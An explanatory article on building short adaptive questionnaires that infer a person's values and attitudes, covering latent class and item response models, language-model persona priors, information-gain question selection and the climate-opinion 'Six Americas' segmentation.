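# Learning a population's values from a short adaptive questionnaire

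## The task: inferring many attitudes from a few answers

In an adaptive questionnaire, each new question depends on the answers a person has already given. Survey researchers use adaptive questionnaires to save people time. Computer scientists also use them to predict answers to questions that nobody has asked. This is possible because opinions are correlated. In the United States, for example, a person's view of abortion is a fair guide to their views on immigration and environmental rules.

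A survey might have ninety questions on family, religion, work and politics, each with four possible answers, while a respondent has the patience for only five. A computer system asks her five questions, one at a time, and must then estimate the probability of each possible answer to the other eighty-five.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) set a task much like this one in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*. They started from WorldValuesBench, which contains more than 94,000 people's answers to 290 questions about values and beliefs. They kept the 91 questions with four ordered answer options and the 88,459 people who had answered at least 80% of them. They drew five of these questions at random as prediction targets, and the system could choose which of the other 86 to ask.

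Those 86 questions are the question bank, the full set from which the system may choose. The budget is the number of questions it may ask one respondent, and the target questions are the unasked ones whose answers it tries to predict. The system also needs a reference population, a set of other people, real or simulated, whose answers show which opinions tend to go together. It produces a profile of the respondent, which contains a probability for each answer she might give and usually a probability that she belongs to each of several groups of like-minded people.

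The main reason not to ask all ninety questions is that people stop answering. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence. Several meta-analyses of mail surveys found lower response rates for longer questionnaires, and a shorter US census form brought more replies in an experiment, although researchers still disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. Length can also make the answers of those who continue less reliable, since people tick the same box down the page more often in long questionnaires than in short ones.

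Let *Y* be the list of answers that a respondent would give to every question in the survey, and let *Z* be the part of *Y* that the system has to predict. After *t* questions, the system uses the history *h*ₜ, which contains the questions so far and their answers, to compute p(*Z* | *h*ₜ), the probability of each possible *Z* given that history. If the system can ask only *T* questions, the best way to choose them is the one that leaves the least uncertainty in p(*Z* | *h*_T), averaged over the answers that respondents might give.

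### Probabilities and how to score them

Suppose 1,000 people have already taken the survey and 400 of them called religion very important in their lives. Before a new respondent has answered anything, a sensible probability that she would do the same is 40%. This is called the prior. She then answers that she attends a religious service every week. Of the 400 people who called religion very important, 240 attend weekly, as do 60 of the other 600. So 240 of the 300 weekly attenders called religion very important, and the probability for the new respondent rises to 240/300, or 80%. This is the posterior, the probability after seeing her answer, and it becomes the prior for the next question.

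After a few questions, too few people share all of the respondent's answers for simple counting to work. Five questions with four answers each allow 1,024 combinations, about one for every person in the example. Ten questions allow more than a million, many times the number of people in WorldValuesBench. A system therefore needs an assumption that lets it learn from people whose answers are similar to the respondent's but not identical. A common assumption is that the population consists of latent groups, which are not directly observed and whose members answer similarly.

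Entropy measures how much uncertainty a set of probabilities leaves. In bits, it is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of zero. In the religion example, where the only issue is whether the respondent would say "very important", the prior of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the posterior of 80% has 0.72, so her answer about services removed a quarter of a bit.

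A system can have low entropy and still be wrong, so researchers also need a score that depends on the respondent's actual answer. They usually use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to that answer. If the system gave 80% to "very important" and she picks it, the loss is 0.22. If she picks something else, and the other answers are counted together as one outcome with a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. A uniform guess over four options has a log loss of 1.386 whatever she answers, and any useful system must get below that. An average log loss of 1.0 would mean that the system typically gave about 37% to the respondent's answer, compared with 25% for the uniform guess.

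The logarithm penalizes exaggerated confidence. Suppose the correct probability is 80%. A system that predicts 80% will have an average loss of 0.50. One that predicts 95% will average 0.64, because its rare failures add so much loss, and one that predicts 60% will average 0.59. Statisticians call a score that rewards the true probability above all others a proper scoring rule. The loss of 0.50 is the same quantity as the entropy of 0.72 bits, converted to natural units at 0.693 per bit. Wang, Wu and Zeevi rely on this link when they use entropy to pick the questions and log loss to grade the predictions. But a fall in entropy guarantees a fall in average log loss only if the system's model of how people answer is right.

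A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted answers occur. If it gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80%, about 80 should match what respondents say. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on OpinionQA, a collection of political survey questions with answers from Americans. They trained a language model, a program that learns to predict text, on past respondents' answers. They then grouped its predictions for new respondents into ten bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The two figures were close after one, four and eight questions, and both rose with more answers.

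A system can be perfectly calibrated across a population without learning anything about the individuals in it. In the religion example, it could do this by giving 40% to every person. Even the best system cannot expect a log loss of zero, because people waver and may answer the same question differently next week. Wang, Zollo and colleagues therefore separate the uncertainty that further answers would remove from the noise that would remain however many answers the system had.

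### Attitudes, preferences and values

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of a particular thing, such as disapproval of a government's immigration policy. A preference ranks one option above another, as when a voter wants better hospitals more than lower taxes. A value is a general principle, such as fairness or loyalty to family, that a person uses to judge many things.

Surveys mostly record attitudes. They record preferences when a question forces a choice between options, but researchers have to infer values from many answers or from what people report about themselves. A question such as "How important is religion in your life?" comes close to asking about a value directly, but the answer is still only a ticked box from someone who may never have thought about religion in those terms.

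These are working definitions, and researchers dispute what a value is. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as guiding principles that can conflict and that each person ranks by importance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines them more broadly as "systematic preferences", so a value is hardly more than a preference that shows up consistently across choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. Readers who see a claim that a system has "learned someone's values" should therefore check what data the system had, which for a questionnaire is usually a handful of attitudes.

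### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares, is a report that MIRI announced as part of its research agenda (*New report*, 2015). It starts from the observation that a machine follows its program, which may fit its programmers' intentions poorly. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so the report looks at systems that learn what to value, for example from cases that people have labelled as good or bad.

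Any such set of cases leaves much open, and a system that could ask questions might ask the wrong ones. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and that asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues (2016) list the general problem as a research topic called "inductive ambiguity identification", which means training a system to detect the cases that its data leave undetermined and notify people of them. An adaptive questionnaire is a small version of this problem in which researchers can measure success. The system computes where it is uncertain, asks about it, and can then compare its predictions with real people's answers.

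The task also involves little evidence. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the attempt to learn a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that captures what humans care about well enough for a machine to pursue it better than people could themselves. That discussion assumes unlimited data and computing power, which a system that serves real people will never have. Such a system will have to act after a short exchange with strangers, on far less evidence than would settle what they value. Much of the technical work tries to learn from behaviour instead of questionnaires. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes methods that infer what people value from their choices and demonstrations. A questionnaire is easier than observing people's lives, but the researcher has to trust what people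 say about themselves.

### Where the method comes from

The central idea comes from a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on how to measure the information an experiment provides. He applied a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication to the probabilities a scientist holds before and after an experiment. He wanted to choose experiments that bring knowledge, whether or not any decision depends on them. Statisticians still use the measure to design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010). If we treat each question as a small experiment, the same measure gives the expected information gain of asking it.

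Latent class analysis added a model of the population. Wang, Wu and Zeevi trace it to a 1974 paper by Leo Goodman. The analyst assumes that respondents fall into a few unobserved classes and uses their answers to estimate how large each class is and how its members tend to answer each question.

Educational testers, meanwhile, built computerized adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers to estimate a test-taker's ability quickly. In 2013 Jacob Montgomery and Josh Cutler argued for using these tests in opinion surveys. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method could shorten a set of political knowledge questions by 40% without losing accuracy. Knowledge is easier to test this way than attitudes, however, because the questions have right answers and a single scale from ignorant to informed describes people fairly well. Attitudes need more than one scale. Zhang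 and colleagues used four dimensions for American political opinions, since two gave larger errors and eight gave no improvement.

Online shops and film sites had a similar problem with new customers. Collaborative filtering predicts one user's ratings from those of users with similar tastes, and in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012) let the system choose which film to ask about next. Unlike Lindley, they value a question by how much they expect the answer to improve the system's recommendation. A question that could not change the recommendation therefore has no value, however much it would reveal about the user's tastes. The right standard for a values questionnaire depends on whether anyone will act on the profile.

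The most recent approach uses language models. Because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people think, they can predict answers to a question that no earlier respondent has seen. Wang, Wu and Zeevi use one to supply answer probabilities for 2,058 personas, which are written descriptions of people, each based on a real American's survey responses. According to *Aplaud* (2026), polling and market research companies such as YouGov and Kantar now offer synthetic survey responses of this kind at scale.

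How well the models predict depends heavily on the information they are given. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave fourteen models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and position, and had them predict the employees' answers to 68 questions about their work. Every model did worse than a forecast that ignored the individual and used only the answer frequencies of other respondents. This was partly because the facts were weak predictors, since a regression on the same eleven fields, fitted to real people, improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Background facts may well be more useful for predicting views on religion or politics than work engagement, but the result is still a good reason to ask people questions instead of guessing from their age and job.

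Knowing some of a person's answers helps a model predict the rest, but the model may need a fair number of them. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested three language models on this task, using two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles. The baseline was a crude method that found the known question with the most similar wording and derived the new answer from the old one. The models mostly beat the baseline, but their lead shrank as the share of known answers fell, and in one of the surveys it disappeared. A short questionnaire also supplies only a small share of a person's answers.

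This approach raises three questions. The first is how accurate the predictions are for one person after only a few answers. The second is whether the questionnaire is valid, meaning that it measures values and not only which boxes people tick. Accurate predictions would not settle this. The third is whose values a respondent's profile represents, since in the survey of ninety questions she gave five answers and the system filled in the other eighty-five with the help of other people's answers.

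## Latent groups and how answers reveal them

With a latent class model, a system that has five of a respondent's answers and needs to predict eighty-five more can work out which latent group she probably belongs to, then predict that she will answer roughly as that group does. Munro and Ng (2020), in *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses*, find an earlier version of the model than Goodman's in a 1950 paper by Lazarsfeld on surveys with yes-or-no answers.

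The model requires the share of the population in each group and the probability that a member of each group gives each answer. It also assumes that once a person's group is known, her answer to one question gives no further information about her answer to another. Here is a small population with three groups and three yes-or-no questions.

| Group | Share of population | "Yes" to question 1 | "Yes" to question 2 | "Yes" to question 3 |
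|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Before a new respondent answers anything, the prior for each group is its share of the population. The system asks question 1 and she says no. Half the population is in A and a tenth of A says no, so 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the population is in A and says no. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B and 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 for C. Dividing each figure by their total, 0.41, gives the posterior, which is about 12% for A, down from 50%, and 44% each for B and C.

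She then says yes to question 2. Multiplying by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling again gives 12% for A, 79% for B and 9% for C. A "yes" here is nine times as common in B as in C, so the odds of B against C go from even to nine to one. The probability of A stays at 12% because half of A says yes to question 2, the same as the chance the system had already given this respondent of saying yes.

In general, if π_g is the share of group g and y₁ to yₜ are the answers so far, the posterior is

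p(g | y₁, …, yₜ) = π_g · p(y₁ | g) · … · p(yₜ | g) ÷ S,

where S is the sum of the same product over all the groups. The order of the answers makes no difference, since multiplication can go in any order. To predict an answer y to a question the system has not asked, it averages the groups' answer probabilities, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | y₁, …, yₜ) = Σ_g p(y | g) · p(g | y₁, …, yₜ).

For question 3, which the respondent has not answered, this comes to 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 78%. The figure was 47% before the first answer and 64% after it.

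The numbers in the table are estimated from people who have already taken the whole survey, but whose groups are unknown. The usual method, expectation-maximization, starts with a guess at the table and uses the formula above to compute each past respondent's group probabilities. It then recalculates the table, counting someone with a 79% chance of being in B as 0.79 of a member of B, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The resulting table can fit the answers better than any similar table without being the best fit overall, so careful analysts run the procedure from many starting points.

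Ninety questions with four answers each allow 4⁹⁰ combinations, a number with 55 digits. A model with ten groups describes all of them with only 2,709 numbers, made up of nine free group shares and 270 free answer probabilities for each group.

### What independence rules out

Under the independence assumption, answers can still be correlated across the population. In the example, 35% of people who say yes to question 1 also say yes to question 3, compared with 64% of those who say no to question 1, so the first answer helps predict the third. This correlation comes entirely from the mixture of groups. Within group B, 90% say yes to question 3 whatever they said to question 1.

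In real surveys, this assumption is least accurate when two questions are nearly the same. Suppose the system follows question 1 with a rewording of it, and the respondent says no again, as almost anyone would. The second "no" adds almost no information, but the formula counts it as fresh evidence and cuts the probability of A from 12% to under 2%. A questionnaire that asks about religion in five ways will therefore make the system's estimates for religious people far too confident.

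Subtler links cause the same problem. In the model that Munro and Ng propose, people share a type because they get their information from the same source, such as a television channel. They note that assuming independence then rules out preferences that affect answers to several questions for reasons unrelated to the source. For example, two viewers of the same channel may differ on both pensions and health care because one of them is seventy, and a model based only on the channel will not capture that.

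Analysts cannot check the assumption directly because they never observe the groups. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling*, a 2012 paper on latent models of who answers surveys, cites the standard advice to check whether the model as a whole accounts for most of the association among the answers. If it does not, the analyst can add groups, splitting a large group with internal divisions into two smaller ones without them. The analyst can also use a mixed membership model, in which one person can belong partly to several groups. Munro and Ng report that every model of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary mixture of groups, so this option changes how the model represents groups more than it changes the underlying logic.

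The prior can also differ between respondents. Munro and Ng let the mix of types depend on a known fact about each person, in their example whether the person lives in a mostly Republican or mostly Democratic county. The county shifts the starting probabilities, and only the answers change them after that.

### Scales instead of groups

Item response theory drops the groups and gives each person a position on a continuous scale. It comes from educational testing, where the scale is ability, though Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, also list uses in personality, health and political voting. In the common two-parameter version, a person at position θ says yes with probability

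p(yes | θ) = exp(d + aθ) ÷ (1 + exp(d + aθ)).

The number d sets how popular "yes" is overall, and a sets how sharply the question separates people. With d = 0 and a = 1, the probability of "yes" is 50% for someone at the middle of the scale and 73% for someone one unit above it. Raising a to 2 increases the 73% to 88%. For questions with ordered options, such as "not at all" to "very", the graded response model uses a curve of this shape for the probability of answering at or above each level. Subtracting the probabilities for adjacent levels gives the probability of each option.

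This model is mathematically close to the latent class model. Both assume that a person's answers are independent of one another, given the person's group or position on the scale. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI*, a 2025 survey of such models, presents the two together, with an integral over the scale replacing the sum over groups. *Estimating Racial and Ethnic Healthcare Quality Disparities Using Exploratory Item Response Theory* (2023) uses both, keeping the independence assumption but replacing a normal distribution of traits with a few classes. In practice, the integral also tends to be replaced by a sum over points. When Wang, Wu and Zeevi compared scale models with their personas, they replaced the scale with a grid of points and updated each point's weight by the same multiplication that moved the respondent towards group B.

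A group may have any answer probabilities, but neighbouring positions on a scale must have similar ones, and moving up the scale can only push the answer to a given question in one direction. When this restriction is true, the model needs less data. It is not true in the running example. Group B is in the middle on question 1, A on question 2 and C on question 3, so no single ordering of the groups fits all three questions. Two scales would be enough, but each extra scale multiplies the size of the grid. With twenty points per scale, two scales need 400 grid points and three need 8,000. Wang, Wu and Zeevi stopped at three scales, and fitting took 68 minutes for one version and 124 for the other.

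Chen and colleagues advise using classes to sort people into groups and a continuous scale to give them scores. A system that only has to predict answers can use whichever gives the lower log loss.

### Personas and answer sequences

Ordinary latent class models and scales estimate answer probabilities from people's replies, so many people have to answer a question before a system can use it. The persona model of Wang, Wu and Zeevi keeps the latent class formulas but gets the probabilities from a language model. Each of the 2,058 personas serves as a group. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona's description and a survey question, and asked it for the probability of each of the four answers. Over 91 questions, that makes about 187,000 sets of probabilities, all computed before the first respondent arrives.

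The prompt told the language model to avoid probabilities of zero and one unless the persona left no other possibility. This matters because a single zero in the formula's product eliminates a persona, whatever the respondent says afterwards.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi started with the personas and used real answers only to set the group shares. They ran expectation-maximization on the answers of some 70,000 people, which took four minutes and gave very little weight to personas who resemble few real people. Adding a question requires only another round of prompts, not a new survey. The drawback is that the table now contains a language model's guesses about how people like each persona would answer. On WorldValuesBench, these guesses were good enough to beat the scale models by a modest margin.

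Wang, Zollo and colleagues do not use the table. They argue that nobody knows how to write down a model of a person's political opinions, and that a system does not need one if it can predict her answers. They shuffled each past respondent's question-answer pairs, joined them into one long text, and trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each answer from everything before it. For a new respondent, the system gives the model her answers so far, followed by the target question, and reads off the probability of each possible answer.

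This approach treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers she has not yet given. The system can explore this uncertainty by simulation. It draws a plausible answer to one question, adds it to the text, and uses the updated text to draw the next answer. A long run of these draws gives one guess at her full set of answers. If the guesses differ widely, the system may still have a lot to learn about her, or she may be someone whose answers vary.

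Without latent groups, the method no longer has to assume that answers are independent within each group. A language model that has seen thousands of people answer two similar questions alike can learn that the second answer adds little information, whereas the latent class formula would count the same evidence twice. But the model has to learn some properties that the formula guarantees, such as that the order of the questions should not matter. Wang, Zollo and colleagues shuffle the questions during training to teach this, but the model learns it only approximately. The method also needs data from many past respondents, which the persona method does not. And there is no table of each group's beliefs, so a researcher cannot look up why the system predicts a "yes" to question 3.

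### Six Americas

The best place to see latent groups at work on real opinions is a study of climate change. Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, surveyed 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008. The questionnaire took the average person 50 minutes, so they split it into two sittings. From the answers they took 36 variables covering people's beliefs about global warming, their involvement in the issue, their behaviour, and what they wanted government, companies and citizens to do. Latent class analysis of these variables produced six segments, now known as Global Warming's Six Americas:

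- The Alarmed (18%) are convinced that warming is happening and urgent, and already act on it.
- The Concerned (33%) agree that it is serious but do less about it.
- The Cautious (19%) think it is a problem, without much certainty or urgency.
- The Disengaged (12%) have hardly thought about it and often answer "don't know".
- The Doubtful (11%) are split on whether it is happening, and see any harm as far off.
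- The Dismissive (7%) mostly believe that it is not happening and oppose action against it.

The segments give a pollster information that the usual background questions don't. Maibach and colleagues measured support for nine policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Segment alone explained 41% of the variation in support, political ideology alone explained 12%, and demographics including age, income, education and race explained 1%. Adding ideology and demographics to the segment left the figure at 41%. The comparison favors the segments a little, because some of the 36 segmentation variables already measured how much people thought the country should do about warming, but the gap is too wide for this overlap to explain all of it.

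Few surveys have room for 36 questions on one topic, so the team also built shorter forms. A simple scoring rule that used all 36 variables put 91% of respondents in the same segment as the original analysis, and a 15-question version did so for 84%. The 15-question version was least accurate for the Doubtful segment, where it correctly classified only 60% of respondents.

In *Six Americas short survey*, Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018) then cut the number of questions to four. They pooled eleven national surveys, ranked the 15 questions by how well they predicted a person's segment, and added them to a statistical model one at a time until it was about 70% accurate in every segment. The four questions ask how worried the respondent is, how important the issue is to her personally, and how much she thinks warming will harm her and future generations. On people whose answers were not used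 to build the model, accuracy ranged from 70% for the Doubtful to 87% for the Dismissive. Random labels would average 17%. Chryst and colleagues describe these figures as the share of each segment's members whom the four questions identify, but one of their tables lists the same numbers as the share of people given each label who belong there. By that table, the four questions identify between 67% and 89% of a segment's members.

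Accuracy here means only agreement with the segment that the long form assigns. Nobody has an independent record of which respondents are really Cautious, for example. The long form also contains the same four questions, so if a respondent misreads the question about worry, her mistake affects both results and makes them more likely to agree. George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication states in its 2011 manual for the earlier short forms that their accuracy is relative to the original analysis.

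The overlap between the questionnaires seems to raise their agreement. Chryst and colleagues compared the four questions with the full 36 on three sets of people. Agreement, averaged across the six segments, was 76% for people held out from the eleven pooled surveys, 76% in a national survey from March 2016, and 71% in a telephone survey of Colorado. In two other national surveys, they compared the four questions with the 15-question form, and agreement was higher, at 81% and 82%. Four questions make up a larger share of 15 than of 36, so one would expect higher agreement if some of it comes from comparing answers with themselves. The simpler scoring of the 15-question form may also account for part of the difference.

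A repeat test avoids the problem by comparing two separate sets of answers. When 241 people took the four-question form twice, two to three weeks apart, their segments on the two occasions correlated at 0.66. That is a fair amount of movement for a label meant to describe a person's outlook. In an earlier study, a single question asking people which of the six groups they belonged to had a similar retest correlation of 0.67.

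### Groups, or cuts through a continuum

Maibach and colleagues write that the six segments "formed a continuum", and the segments' averages support this. On a nine-point scale of certainty that warming is happening, they average 8.7, 7.9, 6.5, 5.9, 5.1 and 3.1, from the Alarmed to the Dismissive, with no obvious gap separating distinct kinds of people. The four-question form's errors are also consistent with a continuum. When it and the long form disagreed about whether someone was Alarmed, the other label was nearly always Concerned, the next segment.

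A single dimension does not fully describe the segments, however. When people were asked how much they had thought about global warming, the Alarmed scored highest and the Disengaged lowest, but the Dismissive came second. Chryst and colleagues propose that two dimensions underlie the segments, acceptance of climate science and involvement in the issue. On this account, the Disengaged are people with low involvement, whether or not they would accept climate science if they thought about it.

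The data did not determine the number of segments either. Maibach and colleagues tried only five, six and seven, because they wanted a scheme that campaigns could use. They ran each version from 5,000 random starting points and got the same solution every time, which shows that the computation was stable. Seven segments fitted slightly better than six, but they preferred six because the segments were easier to interpret. Studies elsewhere found three segments in Singapore and five in Germany, where no dismissive group appeared, while two studies of Australia found four and six. The two Australian studies should probably have found the same number if the segments were natural kinds of people.

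Psychologists use a family of methods called taxometric analysis to test whether the structure behind a set of symptoms is categorical or continuous. *Categories or dimensions* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for autism, ADHD and language disorders. According to *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, the recommended way to choose a model is to fit several kinds and keep the one that fits best. But a good fit for the latent class model is weak evidence that classes exist, since enough small groups placed side by side can imitate any continuum, as the grid of points does for a scale. Some models combine classes with a scale. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), each person belongs to a class and also has a position on a scale within it.

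If the structure is continuous, the boundaries between groups have to come from outside criteria. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* makes this point about psychiatric cut-offs, which could be based on who should get treatment, for example. For the Six Americas, the criterion was usefulness to campaigners. That is a good reason to draw a line, but it doesn't show that a person just over the line differs in kind from her neighbour.

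Groups need not correspond to real types of people to be useful for prediction. Wang, Wu and Zeevi merged their personas into 200 clusters and the predictions barely changed, but that doesn't show that there are 200 types of people. The distinction matters when someone uses the groups to describe a population. Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal report in *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* that the Alarmed grew from 15% of Americans in 2014 to 26% in 2024. If worry varies along a continuum, this could happen because many people became slightly more worried and some of them passed the cutoff for the Alarmed group. Describing the Alarmed as a distinct type of person whose numbers are growing would suggest a more dramatic change.

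### What a correct label leaves open

Even a correct segment label does not determine what a respondent thinks. Among the Cautious, 49% agree that humans cause global warming, so a guess based on the label alone would be right only about half the time on one of the central questions in the debate. Even among the Alarmed, where 88% agree, such a guess would be wrong for about one person in eight.

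About 57% of the whole sample agree, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about any one person's answer. The segment sizes and averages imply that knowing a person's segment with certainty would reduce this to 0.70 bits on average, a drop of less than a third. This question is a favourable case, because human causation was one of the 36 variables used to define the segments.

Segment names can also mislead about policy. The Dismissive leaned towards supporting more funding for renewable energy research, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). The Alarmed averaged lower, at the midpoint of 2.50, on raising the gasoline tax and returning the money through lower income tax.

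A profile should therefore keep all the group probabilities instead of only the most likely label. In the running example, a system that simply assigns the respondent to group B will predict a "yes" to question 3 with 90% confidence, when her answers support only 78%. If the table is right, this raises the expected log loss on that question from 0.53 to 0.59. It also ignores the 12% chance that she belongs to group A, where four in five people would say no.

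## Choosing the next question

The system also uses the group probabilities that predict a respondent's answers to choose her next question. For each question in the bank, it computes how uncertain her group would be after each possible answer. The question's expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty, weighted by each answer's probability.

Let H(G) be the current entropy of the group probabilities, p(a) the probability of answer a, and H(G | a) the entropy after that answer. Then

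gain = H(G) − Σ_a p(a) · H(G | a).

In the running example, groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. A new respondent has a 59% chance of answering yes to question 1 and a 41% chance of answering no. A yes would reduce the entropy to 0.93 bits, and a no would reduce it to 1.41. The weighted average is 1.13, so the expected gain from question 1 is about 0.36 bits. The table gives the expected gain for the original three questions and a new fourth one.

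| Question | "Yes" in A, B, C | Gain at the start | After "yes" to question 1 | After "no" to question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 40%, 10% | 0.36 | – | – |
| 2 | 50%, 90%, 10% | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 20%, 90%, 50% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 60%, 50%, 60% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give a second formula for the same quantity:

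gain = H(answer) − Σ_g p(g) · H(answer | g).

This is the uncertainty about the respondent's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if her group were known. For question 1, the two terms are 0.98 and 0.62 bits, so the difference is again 0.36 bits.

The second formula shows why question 4 is nearly useless. Because 57% of the population says yes, the answer is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. But it is almost as hard to predict within each group, where the average entropy is 0.98 bits. Selecting the question with the most uncertain answer would therefore favor question 4 over question 1. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, describe this rule as common practice and show how it fails when engineers place temperature sensors in a building. The rule tends to put sensors at the edges, where their readings are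 hardest to predict from one another, which wastes part of each sensor's range.

The gain is only an average, and a single answer can increase the uncertainty. A respondent who says yes to question 1 probably belongs to A, and the entropy falls to 0.93 bits. Only a fifth of A would say yes to question 3, so if she does, the entropy rises to 1.22 bits.

### Why adapting helps

After a "yes" to question 1, question 3 is more than twice as useful as question 2. After a "no", question 2 is more useful. A "yes" leaves A at 76% and B at 20%, so the system mostly needs to tell these two groups apart, and question 3 does that best because 20% of A and 90% of B say yes to it. A "no" leaves B and C at 44% each, and question 2 separates them well because 90% of one group and 10% of the other say yes to it.

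A system that asks two questions and chooses the second based on the first answer gains 0.70 bits on average. The best fixed pair, questions 1 and 2, gains 0.61 bits. The fixed pair gains less only for the 59% of people who say yes to question 1, because question 2 is the less useful follow-up for them.

### Identifying the group or predicting the answers

A system can also measure information gain about the target questions by replacing H(G) with the entropy of their answers. This can change which question it should ask.

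Suppose the system has to predict a respondent's answer to question 2 and may first ask either question 1 or question 3. Question 1 is the better guide to her group, but it provides only 0.003 bits about her answer to question 2, while question 3 provides 0.028, about nine times as much. A "no" to question 1 makes groups B and C equally likely. Nearly everyone in B says yes to question 2 and nearly everyone in C says no, so the predicted probability of a "yes" only moves from 54% to 50%, even though the system has learned a good deal about her group. Both gains are small because even certainty about her group would remove only 0.26 of the 0.995 bits of uncertainty about her answer to question 2.

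*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives a more extreme case, with 100 equally common types of people and 100 questions, each asking whether the respondent is one particular type. One question is enough to learn whether she is type 100. But a system that tries to identify her exact type has no reason to ask that question first, and may need about 50 questions on average to find that out.

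Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, found the same problem in machine learning. Choosing data to learn a model's internal parameters tends to favour examples that matter little for the predictions people want. Choosing data that are informative about those predictions gave better results across a range of datasets and models. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces this idea to a 1992 paper by David MacKay.

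Wang, Wu and Zeevi's system adds up the entropies of the five target answers and asks the question that should reduce the total most. It treats the targets separately because five questions with four options each have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but only 20 individual answer probabilities. Zhang and colleagues instead try to locate each respondent in their space of political opinion. If researchers know which answers they need, they should choose the questions that best predict those answers. Choosing questions to identify a respondent's group makes more sense when the group is itself the result, as in the Six Americas short form, or when nobody yet knows what the profile will be used to predict.

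### Three ways to plan a questionnaire

Greedy selection chooses each question as though it were the last. In the version that Wang, Wu and Zeevi use, the system repeats five steps until it has used up its budget:

1. For each question it has not yet asked, compute the probability of each answer from the current group probabilities.
2. For each of those answers, compute what the group probabilities would become.
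3. From these, compute the entropy that would remain in the target answers.
4. Average the remaining entropy over the possible answers, and ask the question with the lowest average.
5. Update the group probabilities with the respondent's actual answer.

Greedy selection cannot give up some information now to gain more later. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) points out that the best sequence sometimes starts with a less informative question because it makes much more informative ones possible later. For example, asking whether someone has children may reveal little about her politics, but it could determine which question about schools is worth asking.

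Lookahead takes these later questions into account, but an exact calculation soon becomes too large. With 86 questions and four answers to each, looking one question ahead means scoring 86 candidate questions. Looking two ahead means scoring 29,240 follow-up questions, and three ahead nearly ten million. Wang, Zollo and colleagues therefore use simulation. Their system scores every candidate greedily, keeps the best few, and simulates many possible continuations of the interview for each. In these simulations, a language model supplies the answers and the greedy rule chooses the follow-up questions. The system then asks the candidate that gained the most information on average over the whole continuation.

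In every comparison they ran, this lookahead led to better predictions of target answers than greedy selection did. Zhang and colleagues are less optimistic about planning ahead in general, citing work in which its possible advantage over greedy selection is unlimited in theory but was marginal in experiments. In the running example, lookahead cannot improve on greedy selection when only two questions are asked. Starting with question 1, as the greedy rule does, gains 0.70 bits, compared with 0.69 for the best plan that starts with question 2 and 0.65 for the best that starts with question 3.

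With a fixed short form, everyone answers the same questions, chosen in advance. Finding the best form is also hard, since there are about 35 million ways to pick five questions from 86 and 3.5 trillion ways to pick ten. Researchers usually build it greedily too, adding whichever question most reduces the remaining uncertainty, averaged over the answers people might give. In the running example, this rule picks question 1 and then question 2. Question 3 would reduce uncertainty more than question 2 if asked first, but more of its information overlaps with that from question 1.

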